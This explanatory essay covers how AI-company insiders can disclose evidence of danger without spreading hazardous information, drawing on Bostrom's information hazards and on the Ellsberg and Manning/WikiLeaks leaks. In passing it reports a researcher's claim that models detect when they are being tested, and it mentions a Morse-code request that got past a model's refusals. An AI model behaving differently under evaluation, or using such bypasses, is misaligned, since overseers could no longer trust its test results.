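# Disclosing evidence of AI danger without spreading hazardous information

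## What evidence does an AI insider hold, and which parts of it could do harm?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Much of what anyone knows about the dangers of those systems begins as private knowledge among their staff. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor who has non-public knowledge of an organisation. An insider makes a disclosure by passing that knowledge to someone outside the group allowed to have it, such as a regulator, an outside evaluator, a journalist or the general public. A disclosure made without the organisation's permission is a leak. Government leaks have a long history, and the best-known American leakers are Daniel Ellsberg, Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. An AI insider faces a further difficulty because evidence that a system is dangerous may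 help a stranger build a similar system or misuse the existing one.

Outsiders often have little to go on besides evidence from insiders. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to the opacity of the models and the shortage of technical staff in government, and notes that understanding a system's risks often takes deep familiarity with it. When the paper was written, in June 2025, no US law specifically governed the development of dangerous AI, so an employee could see something alarming happen and have no violation to report. Unlike someone reporting fraud, who can point to the rule and the breach, that employee would have to show the danger itself, which usually takes technical material.

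### A warning without documents

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows that a warning can reach a large audience on testimony alone. Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Huamani also noted that sceptics see AI companies' talk of a threat to humanity as an attempt to make their products seem all-powerful. But Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

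Beyond that, Coxon spoke in general terms. He told Mills that models detect when someone is testing them and that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. That was candid, but it left the public with a forecast and no incident to examine. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Coxon was sincere but rejected his conclusion. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Lambert argues that nobody has proof that self-improving AI would cause the risks these researchers predict, and that people at the leading companies work in surroundings that distort their forecasts.

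Internal documents can support claims about the present more easily than they can answer objections about the future, which no document could answer fully. If models behave differently when they detect a test, the test records would show how often this happens, in which models, and what the staff did about it. These details might persuade a sceptic, but they might also help a developer who wants a model to pass tests it ought to fail, depending on how much of the test they reproduce.

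Evaluators who examine a company's systems with its consent face a milder version of the same choice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a range of options for what they tell the public. They can publish nothing, not even the fact that a review took place. They can disclose the developer, purpose and dates of the review but withhold the findings, which gives readers no basis for judging whether the company dealt with any problems. Or they can publish the main findings and recommendations without the detailed evidence. In that case, according to the paper, it helps if they also state what access they had and what limitations they met, so that readers can judge how much confidence to place in the findings. Including this information adds very little risk of harm.

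Readers also cannot assume that someone else has already checked the claims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reviewed ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system's objectives compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. The sample is small and was coded by one person, but even the upper end of Navaie's confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is about 28%.

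### Information hazards

Detail is valuable in a disclosure, but it can also create what philosophers and AI researchers call an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and errors, though they can also do harm. Bostrom classified these hazards in several ways, including by the form in which the information travels, and three of those forms bear directly on disclosure.

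A data hazard is specific information that someone with the right equipment could work from directly, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.

An idea hazard can do harm without such detail. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, since they can work out the rest. Bostrom adds that merely showing something is possible sometimes makes it more likely that someone else will try it and succeed.

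Information that is already public can still create an attention hazard. There are countless ways to do harm, and an expert who singles out the most potent ones shortens an adversary's search. In Bostrom's example, public debate concentrates on defence against viral attacks, and an adversary who follows it may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than conventional explosives.

An insider who has these distinctions in mind will treat with some care the common reassurances that the sensitive parts are gone or that the information was already on the internet. Redaction, the removal of parts of a document before passing it on, can take out every number and recipe and still leave the idea clear. Earlier publication online is at best a partial defence if nobody had noticed the information there.

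Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who discovers the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An insider who announces that a company has a method too dangerous to describe has likewise revealed that the method exists and hinted at its value.

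Bostrom catalogues these harms without estimating how common or serious they are, or comparing them with the benefits of openness, so finding the right label for a fact doesn't settle whether to publish it. The meaning of "infohazard" has also drifted. Conjecture, an AI company, noted in its internal infohazard policy that people use the word both for information that hurts whoever hears it and for information that makes collective destruction more likely if it spreads. Conjecture was worried about the second kind, in particular insights that would speed up AI capabilities, and told staff to mark every internal project as secret, private or public. With disclosures, too, the concern is mainly what other people could do with the information.

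### The evidence itself

An insider's evidence may range from a memory of a meeting to a copy of the model. The table lists the main kinds, with an example of what each might help establish.

| Kind of evidence | What it is | What it might help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training; whoever has them can run and alter the model | That the model really behaves as the insider claims |
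| Code | The programs that train, run and monitor a model | That a promised monitor was missing or switched off |
| Training techniques | Methods of building or training a model that another developer could copy from a description | That the company is using a method its own staff consider unsafe |
| Ways past safeguards | Requests or procedures that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse | That a protection the company advertises does not hold |
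| Dangerous model outputs | Text, code or designs from a model that would help someone to do harm | That the model gives real help with a harmful task |
| Evaluation scores | Results of capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, including dangerous tasks | That the model passed a danger threshold |
| Incident records | Logs and reports of occasions when a system caused harm or got outside its limits | What happened, and when the company knew |
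| Safety policies | A company's rules on testing, on danger thresholds and on when to stop | What the company undertook to do |
| Emails and meeting notes | Records of what staff knew, said and decided | That managers heard a warning and went ahead |

Training data, the material from which a model learns, could also go on the list. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which considers what companies might show to outside evaluators, includes it as one of four groups of non-public information. The others are deployment configurations (how a company sets a model up for its users), internal evaluation processes and results, and safety mitigations. The paper finds the same trade-off even when the company has agreed to share. Internal test results help outsiders verify a company's safety claims, but every extra person who sees them adds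 to the security risk.

A single file can mix several of these kinds of evidence. An evaluation report may contain a score, the questions, the model's answers and the procedure used to elicit them, and a stranger could do much more harm with some of these than with others. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that rival developers or countries could benefit from working together on some research into assessing dangerous capabilities, but cautions that methods for eliciting more of those capabilities could be sensitive to share, which could apply to the procedure in such a report. The same document mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users made the request in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. The flaw is old and public, but the example shows that one sentence can both report a weakness and explain how to exploit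 it.

Safety policies differ from the other items in the table because many are already public. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed policies that twelve companies had published, and pointed out that a California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish theirs. They scored the policies between 8% and 34% against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Much of the wording was so loose ("may consider", "as appropriate") that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments. An insider can sometimes fill this gap with unpublished emails or minutes that show what the company did.

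### Hazardous, confidential or embarrassing

Companies have several reasons to keep a document private, and people often confuse them. A document is hazardous if someone could use its contents to cause harm. It is commercially confidential if it would give a competitor an advantage, and embarrassing if it would damage the reputation of the company or someone in it. Bostrom's broad definition of information hazards includes "intellectual property hazard" and "embarrassment hazard" as separate types. A company could therefore correctly call an embarrassing memo an information hazard under his definition, even though listeners might think it meant something like bioweapons.

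It is easy to imagine documents that have only one of the properties:

- The price a company pays a supplier is commercially confidential. Nobody could hurt anyone with it, and there is nothing shameful in it.
- An email in which an executive admits to skipping a test that the company had promised in public is embarrassing. It teaches an attacker nothing, and a rival would not build a better product after reading it.
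- A transcript from a routine test in which an unreleased model gave correct steps for making a toxin, a fault that the company then fixed, is hazardous. It reflects rather well on the company and has no commercial value.

Real documents often combine these kinds of information. A new training technique, for example, may be both hazardous and worth a lot of money. The information that whistleblowers disclosed about Theranos, the blood-testing company, was confidential and ruinous to the firm's reputation, but no reader could have used it to hurt anybody. Wilson and colleagues cite Theranos as a case where the trade secret was part of the wrongdoing. They list training techniques, suppliers and advertising strategies as possible trade secrets. They argue that the results of a safety process, such as a finding of substantial risk, may not be trade secrets, so an employee could often raise a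 concern without revealing one.

The "confidential" label is also weak evidence of danger because the company applies it. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in protecting valuable trade secrets, but also points out that they can neutralise whistleblower laws by having employees sign broad nondisclosure agreements. Such an agreement covers both the toxin transcript and the executive's email. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, instead bases protection on what a report is about. As LawAI reads it, the bill protects disclosures about a company's failure to respond to substantial and specific dangers to the public, and about security weaknesses through which someone could steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. A disclosure of the second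 kind can deserve protection and still be hazardous, because a description of a security weakness can help someone exploit it.

### Why AI secrets differ from state secrets

Disclosing most state secrets, such as an informant's name or the time of a raid, endangers particular people or a particular operation, and the danger usually fades once the informant has moved or the raid is over. Disclosing an AI technique has no particular victim, because anyone able to use the technique can copy it for any purpose, and nobody can take it back.

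The harm a disclosure can do depends partly on whether the people who receive it can use it. A training technique is of little use without chips and engineers, and the weights of a large model need powerful computers, but a way past a model's safeguards may need only an ordinary account. Some state secrets, especially weapon designs, are also dangerous because an enemy can use them. Bostrom describes how an enemy obtains the blueprints of a new military technology, or just the idea, and soon replicates it, so that in the next war "we battle our own inventions".

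The difference changes what redaction can achieve. An editor can usually remove an informant's name from a diplomatic cable without losing the story. But if the story is that a certain training method produces dangerous models, removing the method leaves readers with only the insider's word. The audience is also different, because it includes every other company in the field. Coxon complained that AI companies were racing one another, and a leaked technique that helped a trailing company catch up would have made the race faster.

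## What did Ellsberg hold back, and why?

In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the main body of the Pentagon Papers but kept back four volumes on peace negotiations. Most of what he leaked was the kind of secret that grows less dangerous with time, and philosophers who write about leaking have since cited his restraint. The Pentagon Papers were a secret Defense Department history of American decisions on Vietnam, about 7,000 pages in 47 volumes, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara commissioned in 1967. Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military, helped write the history and was one of very few people to read all of it.

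The case against the government did not rest on any military secret. According to *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick, 2019), the first newspaper articles revealed that secret American raids on North Vietnam had been under way for months by the time Congress authorised escalation in August 1964. They also revealed that President Lyndon Johnson decided in April 1965 to use ground troops for offensive action, and hid the change from the public.

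Ellsberg thought the history's force came from repetition. In *Daniel Ellsberg's Efforts to Release the Pentagon Papers to Congress*, a chapter of his memoir *Secrets* (2002), he recounts telling one senator that no single page mattered much and that a reader might need a thousand to get the full effect. He therefore wanted to release a great deal of text, but he could leave parts of it out. For example, a reader didn't need the cables' serial numbers to follow two decades of deception.

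### Congress first

Ellsberg began copying the study in October 1969 and took it the next month to Senator J. William Fulbright, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. According to The Intercept's *How Neil Sheehan Really Got the Pentagon Papers*, he thought that the government was less likely to prosecute him for going to Congress than for going to the press, and that hearings would give the study more credibility than news stories would. Later events gave some support to his view of the legal risk. When the FBI questioned RAND's head, Harry Rowen, in April 1970 about a report that Ellsberg had given Fulbright the papers, Rowen replied that this would not be a security breach because Fulbright was entitled to have them. Ellsberg later learned that the FBI then dropped the inquiry to avoid the embarrassment of crossing a powerful senator.

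But Fulbright never published anything. His aide Norvil Jones worried that if a chairman released classified papers on his own, the whole Senate could lose access to such material. Fulbright asked the Defense Department for an official copy several times without success, and by December 1970 he was asking Ellsberg, "Isn't it after all only history?"

Other politicians had their own reasons for not releasing the study. Senator George McGovern promised to read it into the Senate record, then withdrew a week later because he was running for president. Senator Gaylord Nelson showed so little interest in unconventional tactics that Ellsberg left without offering him the papers. Senator Charles Mathias wanted material to use against the sitting president, Richard Nixon, so he took a more recent National Security Council document instead. Representative Pete McCloskey accepted several volumes but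 felt he had to request the study through official channels before using them.

According to Ellsberg, none of the people who refused him objected that publication would endanger soldiers or wreck peace talks. They worried about the Senate's standing, a campaign, or whether anyone still cared. An insider would be wrong to take such refusals as a judgment of how dangerous the material is.

### How the copies got away

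In August 1970 Ellsberg gave about 1,000 pages to three researchers at the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank, as background for a book. They agreed not to quote from the pages or admit to having them. Without telling Ellsberg, they then gave a copy to Neil Sheehan, a reporter at the New York Times. One of the three, Marcus Raskin, thought Ellsberg was too cautious and too slow, according to Raskin's son. Ellsberg was later horrified to discover that the institute had copies lying around its office.

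Ellsberg still did not know that Sheehan had any of the study when he offered to show it to him in March 1971. He describes his terms in another chapter of the memoir, *Daniel Ellsberg's Relations with Neil Sheehan*. Sheehan could read the volumes in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and take notes, but he could not copy them until the Times had decided to publish them at length. Ellsberg feared that somebody at the paper would alert the FBI, which would seize his other copies before anything came out. He knew he could not enforce conditions on a newspaper. Once he let Sheehan take a copy, he told him, "I'll be resigned to the fact that I've lost any control over them."

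While Ellsberg was away, Sheehan and his wife copied the papers at commercial copy shops without Ellsberg's permission. On 23 March Sheehan telephoned his bureau chief, Max Frankel, to say "I got it all". For weeks afterwards he told Ellsberg that the editors were still undecided, though a team was already preparing the series in a New York hotel. Ellsberg eventually agreed to let him have a copy. Ellsberg remembered this happening in April, but a 1971 memo by Sheehan's lawyer, which The Intercept published, puts it on 27 May. Ellsberg did not learn that the Times was going ahead until 12 June, the day printing began, and he did not hear it from Sheehan.

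The breach turned out well for Ellsberg, who had wanted a long series with documents and got one. The Times also had nearly three months to read the papers before publishing. Frankel recalled assuring the publisher that these were "policy studies, not military secrets". But Ellsberg was lucky in the people he chose. Twice, people who shared his view of the war had broken his conditions, thinking they knew better than he did how to use the papers.

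After a court order on 15 June stopped the Times from publishing, Ellsberg wanted the copies to spread. By his count in *Pentagon Papers*, a short summary of the affair, he supplied nineteen newspapers in all, including the Washington Post. Ellsberg explains in *Going Underground*, also from *Secrets*, that the Post had to agree not to print the message numbers or the date and time codes of any cable it reproduced. Critics were already claiming that the Times had compromised American codes. Ellsberg was sure they were wrong, but not sure the government would admit it in court. He and Ben Bagdikian, the Post editor who came to collect the papers, spent much of a night cutting out footnotes.

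Bagdikian also carried a second set to Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska. On the night of 29 June, Gravel read from it at a hastily called subcommittee hearing, entered the rest into the record and gave reporters bundles of unpublished documents, which made the disclosure irreversible.

### Who saw the negotiating volumes?

When Ellsberg surrendered to the authorities in Boston on 28 June 1971, he told the crowd that the material he gave Fulbright had included the negotiating studies, and that no newspaper had received them. Sheehan's account in the lawyer's memo supports this. It says that Ellsberg refused to give Sheehan the diplomatic sections that Fulbright had received, because Ellsberg considered them too sensitive for a newspaper. Some later accounts say that Ellsberg never released these volumes to anyone, but he did give them to Fulbright.

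Accounts of his motive differ. The First Amendment Encyclopedia says Ellsberg withheld the volumes because he did not want to interfere with ongoing talks. University of Texas Press, which later published them, says he conceded their "special sensitivity". The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, says in its commentary *Brief for the United States (Secret Portion)* that he feared publication would give the Nixon administration an excuse to halt the negotiations. The Archive bases this account on Ellsberg's public talks and commentaries.

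A leak can damage talks through its content, as when a go-between reads an insult in the newspaper and walks away. The White House could also break off talks it never wanted and blame the leak. In that case the harm comes from a political choice, and almost any leaked document on the subject would serve as the excuse.

Ellsberg's other statements fit the excuse better. In mid-June 1971 he told Newsweek editors that every word of the study should come out in some fashion and that this could only benefit national security. He had also copied the negotiating volumes, and at his 1973 trial, according to Famous Trials, he testified that "not a page" of the study could injure the national defense and that he would not have copied it if he had believed otherwise.

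Ellsberg also cut out the cable numbers, even though he believed they were harmless. In both cases he seems to have considered what his opponents could plausibly blame on him as well as what would do damage. This test is stricter than checking for information hazards alone, but the story loses little when the withheld material is marginal to it.

### What the government predicted

The government's case for stopping the newspapers lets us compare official predictions of harm with the documents themselves, which is rarely possible. On 26 June 1971 Solicitor General Erwin Griswold filed a sealed Supreme Court brief for the government, listing eleven items whose publication could cause "immediate and irreparable harm". The first item, according to the text in Kobrick, was the four negotiating volumes. Griswold argued that similar talks were continuing through third parties, that the earlier go-betweens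 had included the Canadian, Polish, Italian, Romanian and Norwegian governments, and that derogatory remarks about the people involved could close channels that might help end the war.

The newspapers did not have those volumes, but the government claimed not to know exactly what had leaked, and the courts proceeded as if everything had. So Ellsberg got no credit for his restraint when it might have helped the newspapers most. He made his public statement about the negotiating studies two days after Griswold filed the brief and two days before the court ruled.

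The National Security Archive later checked all eleven items against the study. Some were already out of date when Griswold cited them. One was a 1961 plan by the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, an anti-communist alliance, to block part of Laos. By 1971 American law forbade sending US troops there, and the government later printed the full plan in its own edition of the study. Griswold also feared the reaction if readers learned that Lao and South Vietnamese officers had held talks, but by then South Vietnam had invaded Laos and suffered a defeat.

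Other items were too general for an adversary to learn much from them. One was a paragraph estimating how the Soviet Union might respond to the war, such as by sending volunteers. Another was a footnote on the types of weapons it could supply, without quantities. Official censors cut this footnote in one place and left an identical one in another. A 1968 cable from the American ambassador in Moscow discussed likely Soviet reactions to options, all but one of which had already been carried out by 1971. Griswold also objected to a passage in which military chiefs raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a Chinese attack on Thailand, but American officials had repeatedly threatened China with nuclear weapons in the 1950s.

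The brief referred to CIA agents still active in Southeast Asia, but the only clandestine officer the Archive could find by name had already left the agency. The brief also warned about intercepted communications, which the study's writers were not cleared to see. The closest material the Archive found was some 1961 recommendations, such as sending 15 specialists to train South Vietnamese counterparts. The two remaining items, on offence to allies and on prisoners of war, relied heavily on the negotiating volumes.

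A similar thing happened in a closed session of the Post's case. In *The Cynicism of Secrecy*, Bagdikian remembers a Justice Department lawyer producing pages that the lawyer said would leave the country dangerously vulnerable to Soviet attack if they became public. Nieman Reports cites that hearing as an example of officials guarding secrets without knowing that they are already public.

The items that the government printed itself are harder to discount than some of the Archive's judgements about what Moscow or Hanoi already knew, because the Archive presses governments to open their files and its analysts had hindsight.

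The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers on 30 June by six votes to three, holding that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying censorship before publication. It did not declare the papers harmless. Two justices in the majority, Potter Stewart and Byron White, suggested that publication was not in the national interest, but they could not say that it would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

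Griswold went further in a 1989 Washington Post article. According to The Hill's *The morality of government secrecy versus transparency*, he wrote that the documents had exposed a government cover-up and had not threatened national security, contrary to what he had argued to the court. This is strong evidence because it went against his own earlier case, but it concerns the material that the newspapers published in 1971. It does not show what would have happened if the four volumes had come out with the rest.

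### Did holding them back matter?

The volumes came out gradually. Press reports drew on them in 1972, and in the mid-to-late 1970s the government released a censored version to Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official who had worked on the study. The historian George Herring published that version with a commentary in 1983. Prados (2011), in *National Archives (NARA) Releases Pentagon Papers!*, adds that the government fully declassified the four volumes in 2003, at his request, eight years before it declassified the study as a whole. The volumes Ellsberg had leaked remained officially secret until then.

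The volumes Ellsberg held back cover thirteen peace contacts and initiatives under Johnson. The National Security Archive searched their more than 1,000 pages and counted five references to Australia, two to South Korea and one to Thailand, none of them derogatory, and eight to prisoners of war. These findings largely undermine Griswold's warning that publishing the volumes would offend allies with troops or bases in the war and wreck talks about prisoners.

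His warning about go-betweens is harder to dismiss. The Archive replies that books and news articles had already described the secret diplomacy, and that many foreign governments had made their own roles public. But when Herring's edition appeared, twelve years after the leak, University of Texas Press still described a 1965 contact in Paris between American and North Vietnamese diplomats, codenamed "xyz", as virtually unknown. Publication in 1971 would therefore have exposed at least one channel that both sides had kept quiet. It is impossible to establish now whether anyone would have refused to talk as a result.

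The restraint also had a drawback, because Congress was debating in the summer of 1971 whether to set a date for leaving Vietnam, and a record of how an earlier administration had handled its chances for peace would have been relevant. Still, the newspapers could show official deception without that record, and the reason for keeping it secret largely expired when the war ended in 1975. Ellsberg was in effect choosing to delay its release, and a delay of a few years removed most of the risk.

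### The nuclear papers

Delaying a disclosure can also lead to the loss of evidence. Ellsberg had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, and in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) he describes copying papers on American plans for nuclear war as well as the Vietnam study. He set the nuclear papers aside to release later, because the Vietnam War was more urgent and he did not want one disclosure to overshadow the other. Then a storm wrecked the hiding place, and he never recovered them.

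Nixon had learned that Ellsberg had given Mathias a document from the Nixon National Security Council, and feared that he had more, including records of the administration's nuclear threats. Ellsberg calls this fear reasonable but mistaken. The fear led to the burglary of his former psychoanalyst's office, one of the abuses that caused a judge to dismiss the charges against Ellsberg in 1973. The nuclear papers he did have were older, and because they were lost, he never had to decide which pages a newspaper could safely print.

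## What happened when Manning's documents were released in bulk?

Chelsea Manning, an American army intelligence analyst in Iraq, leaked far more than one person could read, whereas Ellsberg had read the whole of the study he leaked. In early 2010, aged 22, she sent documents to WikiLeaks, a website that published leaked material. They included over 90,000 military reports from Afghanistan and over 400,000 from Iraq (The Washington Times, 2017), along with about 250,000 diplomatic cables and files on nearly all the prisoners ever held at Guantánamo Bay. Most of this eventually came out as a bulk release, a large set of documents published without anyone reading through and selecting them.

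### Why Manning thought the documents were safe

Manning explained her choices to her court martial on 28 February 2013, in a statement transcribed by the journalist O'Brien (2013) in *US v Pfc. Manning, Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry*. She had worked with the war reports every day and thought of them as a diary of bombings, ambushes and casualties. She believed a report was sensitive when soldiers wrote it, but usually stopped being sensitive within 48 to 72 hours, once the military had announced the event or the unit had left the area.

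Manning offered the war logs to newspapers first. A reporter at the Washington Post talked to her for about five minutes and did not seem to take her seriously, and nobody at the New York Times returned her message. She then uploaded the logs to WikiLeaks. In an accompanying note, she wrote that they had "already been sanitized of any source identifying information" and suggested taking 90 to 100 days to work out how to release so much data.

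Manning was less sure about the cables, the only set she was "not absolutely certain couldn't harm the United States". She had read nearly all those on Iraq and others that interested her. For the rest she relied on a caption that every cable carried. It allowed wide distribution on the military's secret network, and State Department guidance ruled out using it with captions that limited circulation. Thousands of people could already read the cables, so she concluded that publishing them might embarrass the government but would not damage the country. But the caption only indicated who inside the government could see a cable. Publication could seriously endanger a dissident who had confided in an American diplomat, because the local police could then read the cable too.

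Manning also believed that the Guantánamo files named no sources. Clive Stafford Smith, a lawyer for some of the prisoners, later accepted that the files named some informants, according to *USA v Assange annex 040121* (2021), a London court's summary of the evidence in the extradition case against WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange.

Manning did choose some items individually. The best known is a video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed 11 people, including two Reuters employees. She watched it, looked up the incident and learned that Reuters had failed to get the footage through a freedom of information request. WikiLeaks published it in April 2010. She also picked out papers about 15 people whom Iraqi police had detained over a pamphlet criticising the prime minister, but according to O'Brien's transcript, WikiLeaks wanted more information to confirm the story and never ran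 it.

In August 2013, before her sentencing, Manning said that she "should have worked more aggressively inside the system" (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2013). She had an obvious reason to say this, since it might have earned her a lighter sentence. The judge gave her 35 years, and she served about seven before President Barack Obama commuted most of the sentence.

### The war logs

WikiLeaks made some effort to protect people in the Afghan logs. John Goetz of the German magazine Der Spiegel met Assange in London in the summer of 2010 with reporters from the Guardian and the New York Times. They agreed to look for reports that might endanger innocent people and to edit them. The New York Times relayed a White House request to remove informants' names. Assange replied that he would withhold 15,000 reports and consider removing further names if the NATO-led force in Afghanistan suggested them and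 gave technical help. Goetz told the London court that he did not think the 15,000 had ever come out.

But holding back one batch did not protect the people named in the rest. WikiLeaks published more than 70,000 Afghan reports in July 2010, and a Pentagon task force found over 900 names in them of Afghans it considered potentially at risk. Manning's lawyers argued that the logs were not supposed to name the military's intelligence sources, but according to HuffPost's *Bradley Manning Trial Witness Says Zero Deaths Linked To Names* (2013), soldiers sometimes wrote down the names of villagers who had merely chatted with a patrol. Manning's note to WikiLeaks may therefore have described the rule correctly but been wrong about what the documents contained. The Taliban might not have distinguished between recruited informants and villagers who had only talked to soldiers.

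WikiLeaks redacted the Iraq logs much more heavily. Its newspaper partners could edit only tiny samples by hand, so Hamit Dardagan, a co-founder of the casualty-recording group Iraq Body Count, wrote software that deleted every word not found in an English dictionary. Such a program can remove an Iraqi name without anyone recognising it as a name. According to *USA v Assange annex 040121*, the newspapers pressed WikiLeaks to hurry and it refused. Goetz testified that WikiLeaks redacted more than the Defense Department had when it answered a freedom of information request.

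The software was not a complete solution, and people checked only a sample of the results. When lawyers for the United States told John Sloboda, Iraq Body Count's other co-founder, that the published logs still named sources, he said he had not known. He had also not heard of "jigsaw" risk, where a reader identifies someone by combining details that look harmless separately. For example, a report with no names may still describe a man's job and the building where he met the soldiers.

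The filter also depended on the dangerous words being mostly foreign names in English text. Hazardous laboratory procedures and descriptions of how to train a model consist largely of ordinary English words, so the same program would leave most of them readable.

### How the full cables got out

WikiLeaks released the cables slowly at first. Newspapers began publishing stories from them on 28 November 2010. WikiLeaks recruited partners in other countries, who used their local knowledge to mark what should be redacted. The State Department also gave the document numbers of cables it was concerned about, and Goetz said that WikiLeaks redacted those too. Stefania Maurizi, an Italian journalist who received 4,189 cables, had to keep them encrypted on a computer with no internet connection and never leave the computer unattended.

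By the end of July 2011, WikiLeaks had released only about 20,000 cables, according to a London School of Economics blog post (2011). At that pace, releasing the rest would have taken more than seven years, although Goetz thought the project had about one year to go.

The way Assange had shared the complete set in the summer of 2010 undid this work. He put an encrypted file containing all the cables on a WikiLeaks server so that David Leigh, a Guardian journalist, could download it. Stöcker (2011), in *Leak at WikiLeaks*, recounts that Assange wrote most of the password on a slip of paper and had Leigh memorise a missing word. The password was strong, but once someone has a copy of an encrypted file, the owner cannot change the password that opens that copy.

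The file stayed in a hidden folder on the server after Leigh had downloaded it. In December 2010, when attacks were making the WikiLeaks site hard to reach, the organisation asked supporters to host copies of the site, and some of these copies included the file. Christian Grothoff, a computer scientist who reconstructed the events for Assange's defence, thought it had probably spread by accident among thousands of other files. In Stöcker's account, Daniel Domscheit-Berg, the former German spokesman for WikiLeaks, took data from the server without knowing that it included the cables, and supporters later put that data on a file-sharing network. In both accounts, people had an encrypted copy of every cable without knowing it.

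On 1 February 2011 Leigh published a book about WikiLeaks that printed the full password, including the word he had memorised. The Guardian later said that WikiLeaks had told it the password was temporary, and that WikiLeaks then had seven months to remove the files if it was worried. Grothoff testified that WikiLeaks no longer controlled the copies, and that a public warning might have led people to them.

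Few people made the connection until August. Assange and Domscheit-Berg were feuding publicly, and people associated with Domscheit-Berg's rival project began to talk about the hidden file to show that Assange could not be trusted. On 25 August the German weekly Der Freitag reported that the password was public, without saying where. Assange had phoned the paper's editor before publication because he feared for the informants, and WikiLeaks said it notified the State Department the same day. Over the next few days WikiLeaks rushed out more than 130,000 cables that the government had marked as unclassified.

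Amateur investigators soon matched the book to the file. By 1 September the complete cables were on Cryptome, a website that publishes secret documents, and on file-sharing services. WikiLeaks put all 251,287 on its own site the next day. Five newspapers that had worked with WikiLeaks condemned the decision and said it was Assange's "and his alone", in a statement reproduced in Opinio Juris' *Former Media Partners Condemn Wikileaks* (2011). Anyone could now read the names of sources whom diplomats had marked "strictly protect".

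WikiLeaks could fairly reply that the cables were already public, and the American government had downloaded a copy the previous morning. But WikiLeaks was far better known than the sites that had the cables first, so its release probably brought them more readers. The added harm is hard to estimate, because any intelligence service that wanted the names could have got them a day earlier.

### Deaths, relocations and embarrassment

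Officials began issuing warnings as soon as the Afghan logs appeared. Admiral Mike Mullen, the most senior US military officer, said Assange might have "the blood of some young soldier or that of an Afghan ..." on his hands. A member of the Taliban told the New York Times that the group was studying the logs to find people who had helped American forces.

Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave a milder assessment. He wrote to the Senate in August 2010 that a review had not found that the Afghan logs compromised any sensitive intelligence sources or methods, though he acknowledged the danger to Afghans named in them. That November he told reporters that the cables would have "fairly modest" consequences for foreign policy.

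The best evidence on deaths comes from retired Brigadier General Robert Carr, who had led the Pentagon task force. He testified on 31 July 2013 as the prosecution's first witness at Manning's sentencing. He knew of one Afghan man whom the Taliban said they had killed because of the logs, but he acknowledged that the man's name was not in them, and the judge disregarded the claim. HuffPost adds that Carr did not know of any source in Iraq who had died because the logs named him. As a prosecution witness, Carr had a strong reason to mention such a death, and a large staff had helped him look for one. Courthouse News noted that journalists had not found one either in three years of scrutiny.

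At his plea hearing in June 2024, Assange admitted conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. The prosecutor said that no individual victims qualified under the Crime Victims' Act, and according to The Courier, the judge said she could "surmise" that the release had caused no known physical injury. The hearing added only a little evidence about harm, because both sides had agreed on the prosecutor's statement as part of a plea deal, and it concerned who met the legal definition of a victim. The judge inferred the lack of injury from that agreement and had not investigated the question herself.

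A Pentagon review that BuzzFeed News obtained in 2017 offers only a limited defence of the leaks. More than 20 agencies contributed to it and analysed over 740,000 pages, according to C4ISRNET (2017). They concluded that the release of the Iraq documents would not personally affect current or former US leaders in Iraq, but this finding does not cover the Iraqis who had talked to American soldiers. They expected no significant strategic impact in Afghanistan but warned of possible "serious damage" to informants and the Afghan population. The agencies finished the review on 15 June 2011, eleven weeks before the unredacted cables came out, so they could not have measured what happened to the people named in them.

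The cables named journalists, religious leaders, human rights activists and dissidents as well as officials. In the extradition case, American prosecutors alleged that officials had identified hundreds of people at risk from the WikiLeaks publications and had relocated some of them. The prosecutors said others had since disappeared, or had been arrested or investigated in their own countries, but conceded that they could not prove WikiLeaks had caused the disappearances.

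After the plea hearing, a State Department spokesperson said the department had done "an extraordinary amount of work" to get people out of harm's way. Reuters' *US calls Julian Assange actions dangerous even as judge notes no victims* reports that journalists asked repeatedly for examples of harm and got none. A government has good reasons not to identify people it has hidden, but without examples, outsiders cannot check its claims. If the relocations did happen on this scale, they may partly explain why nobody can point to a death. They would themselves also have been a serious harm, since a person who flees to avoid arrest may lose a home and a career.

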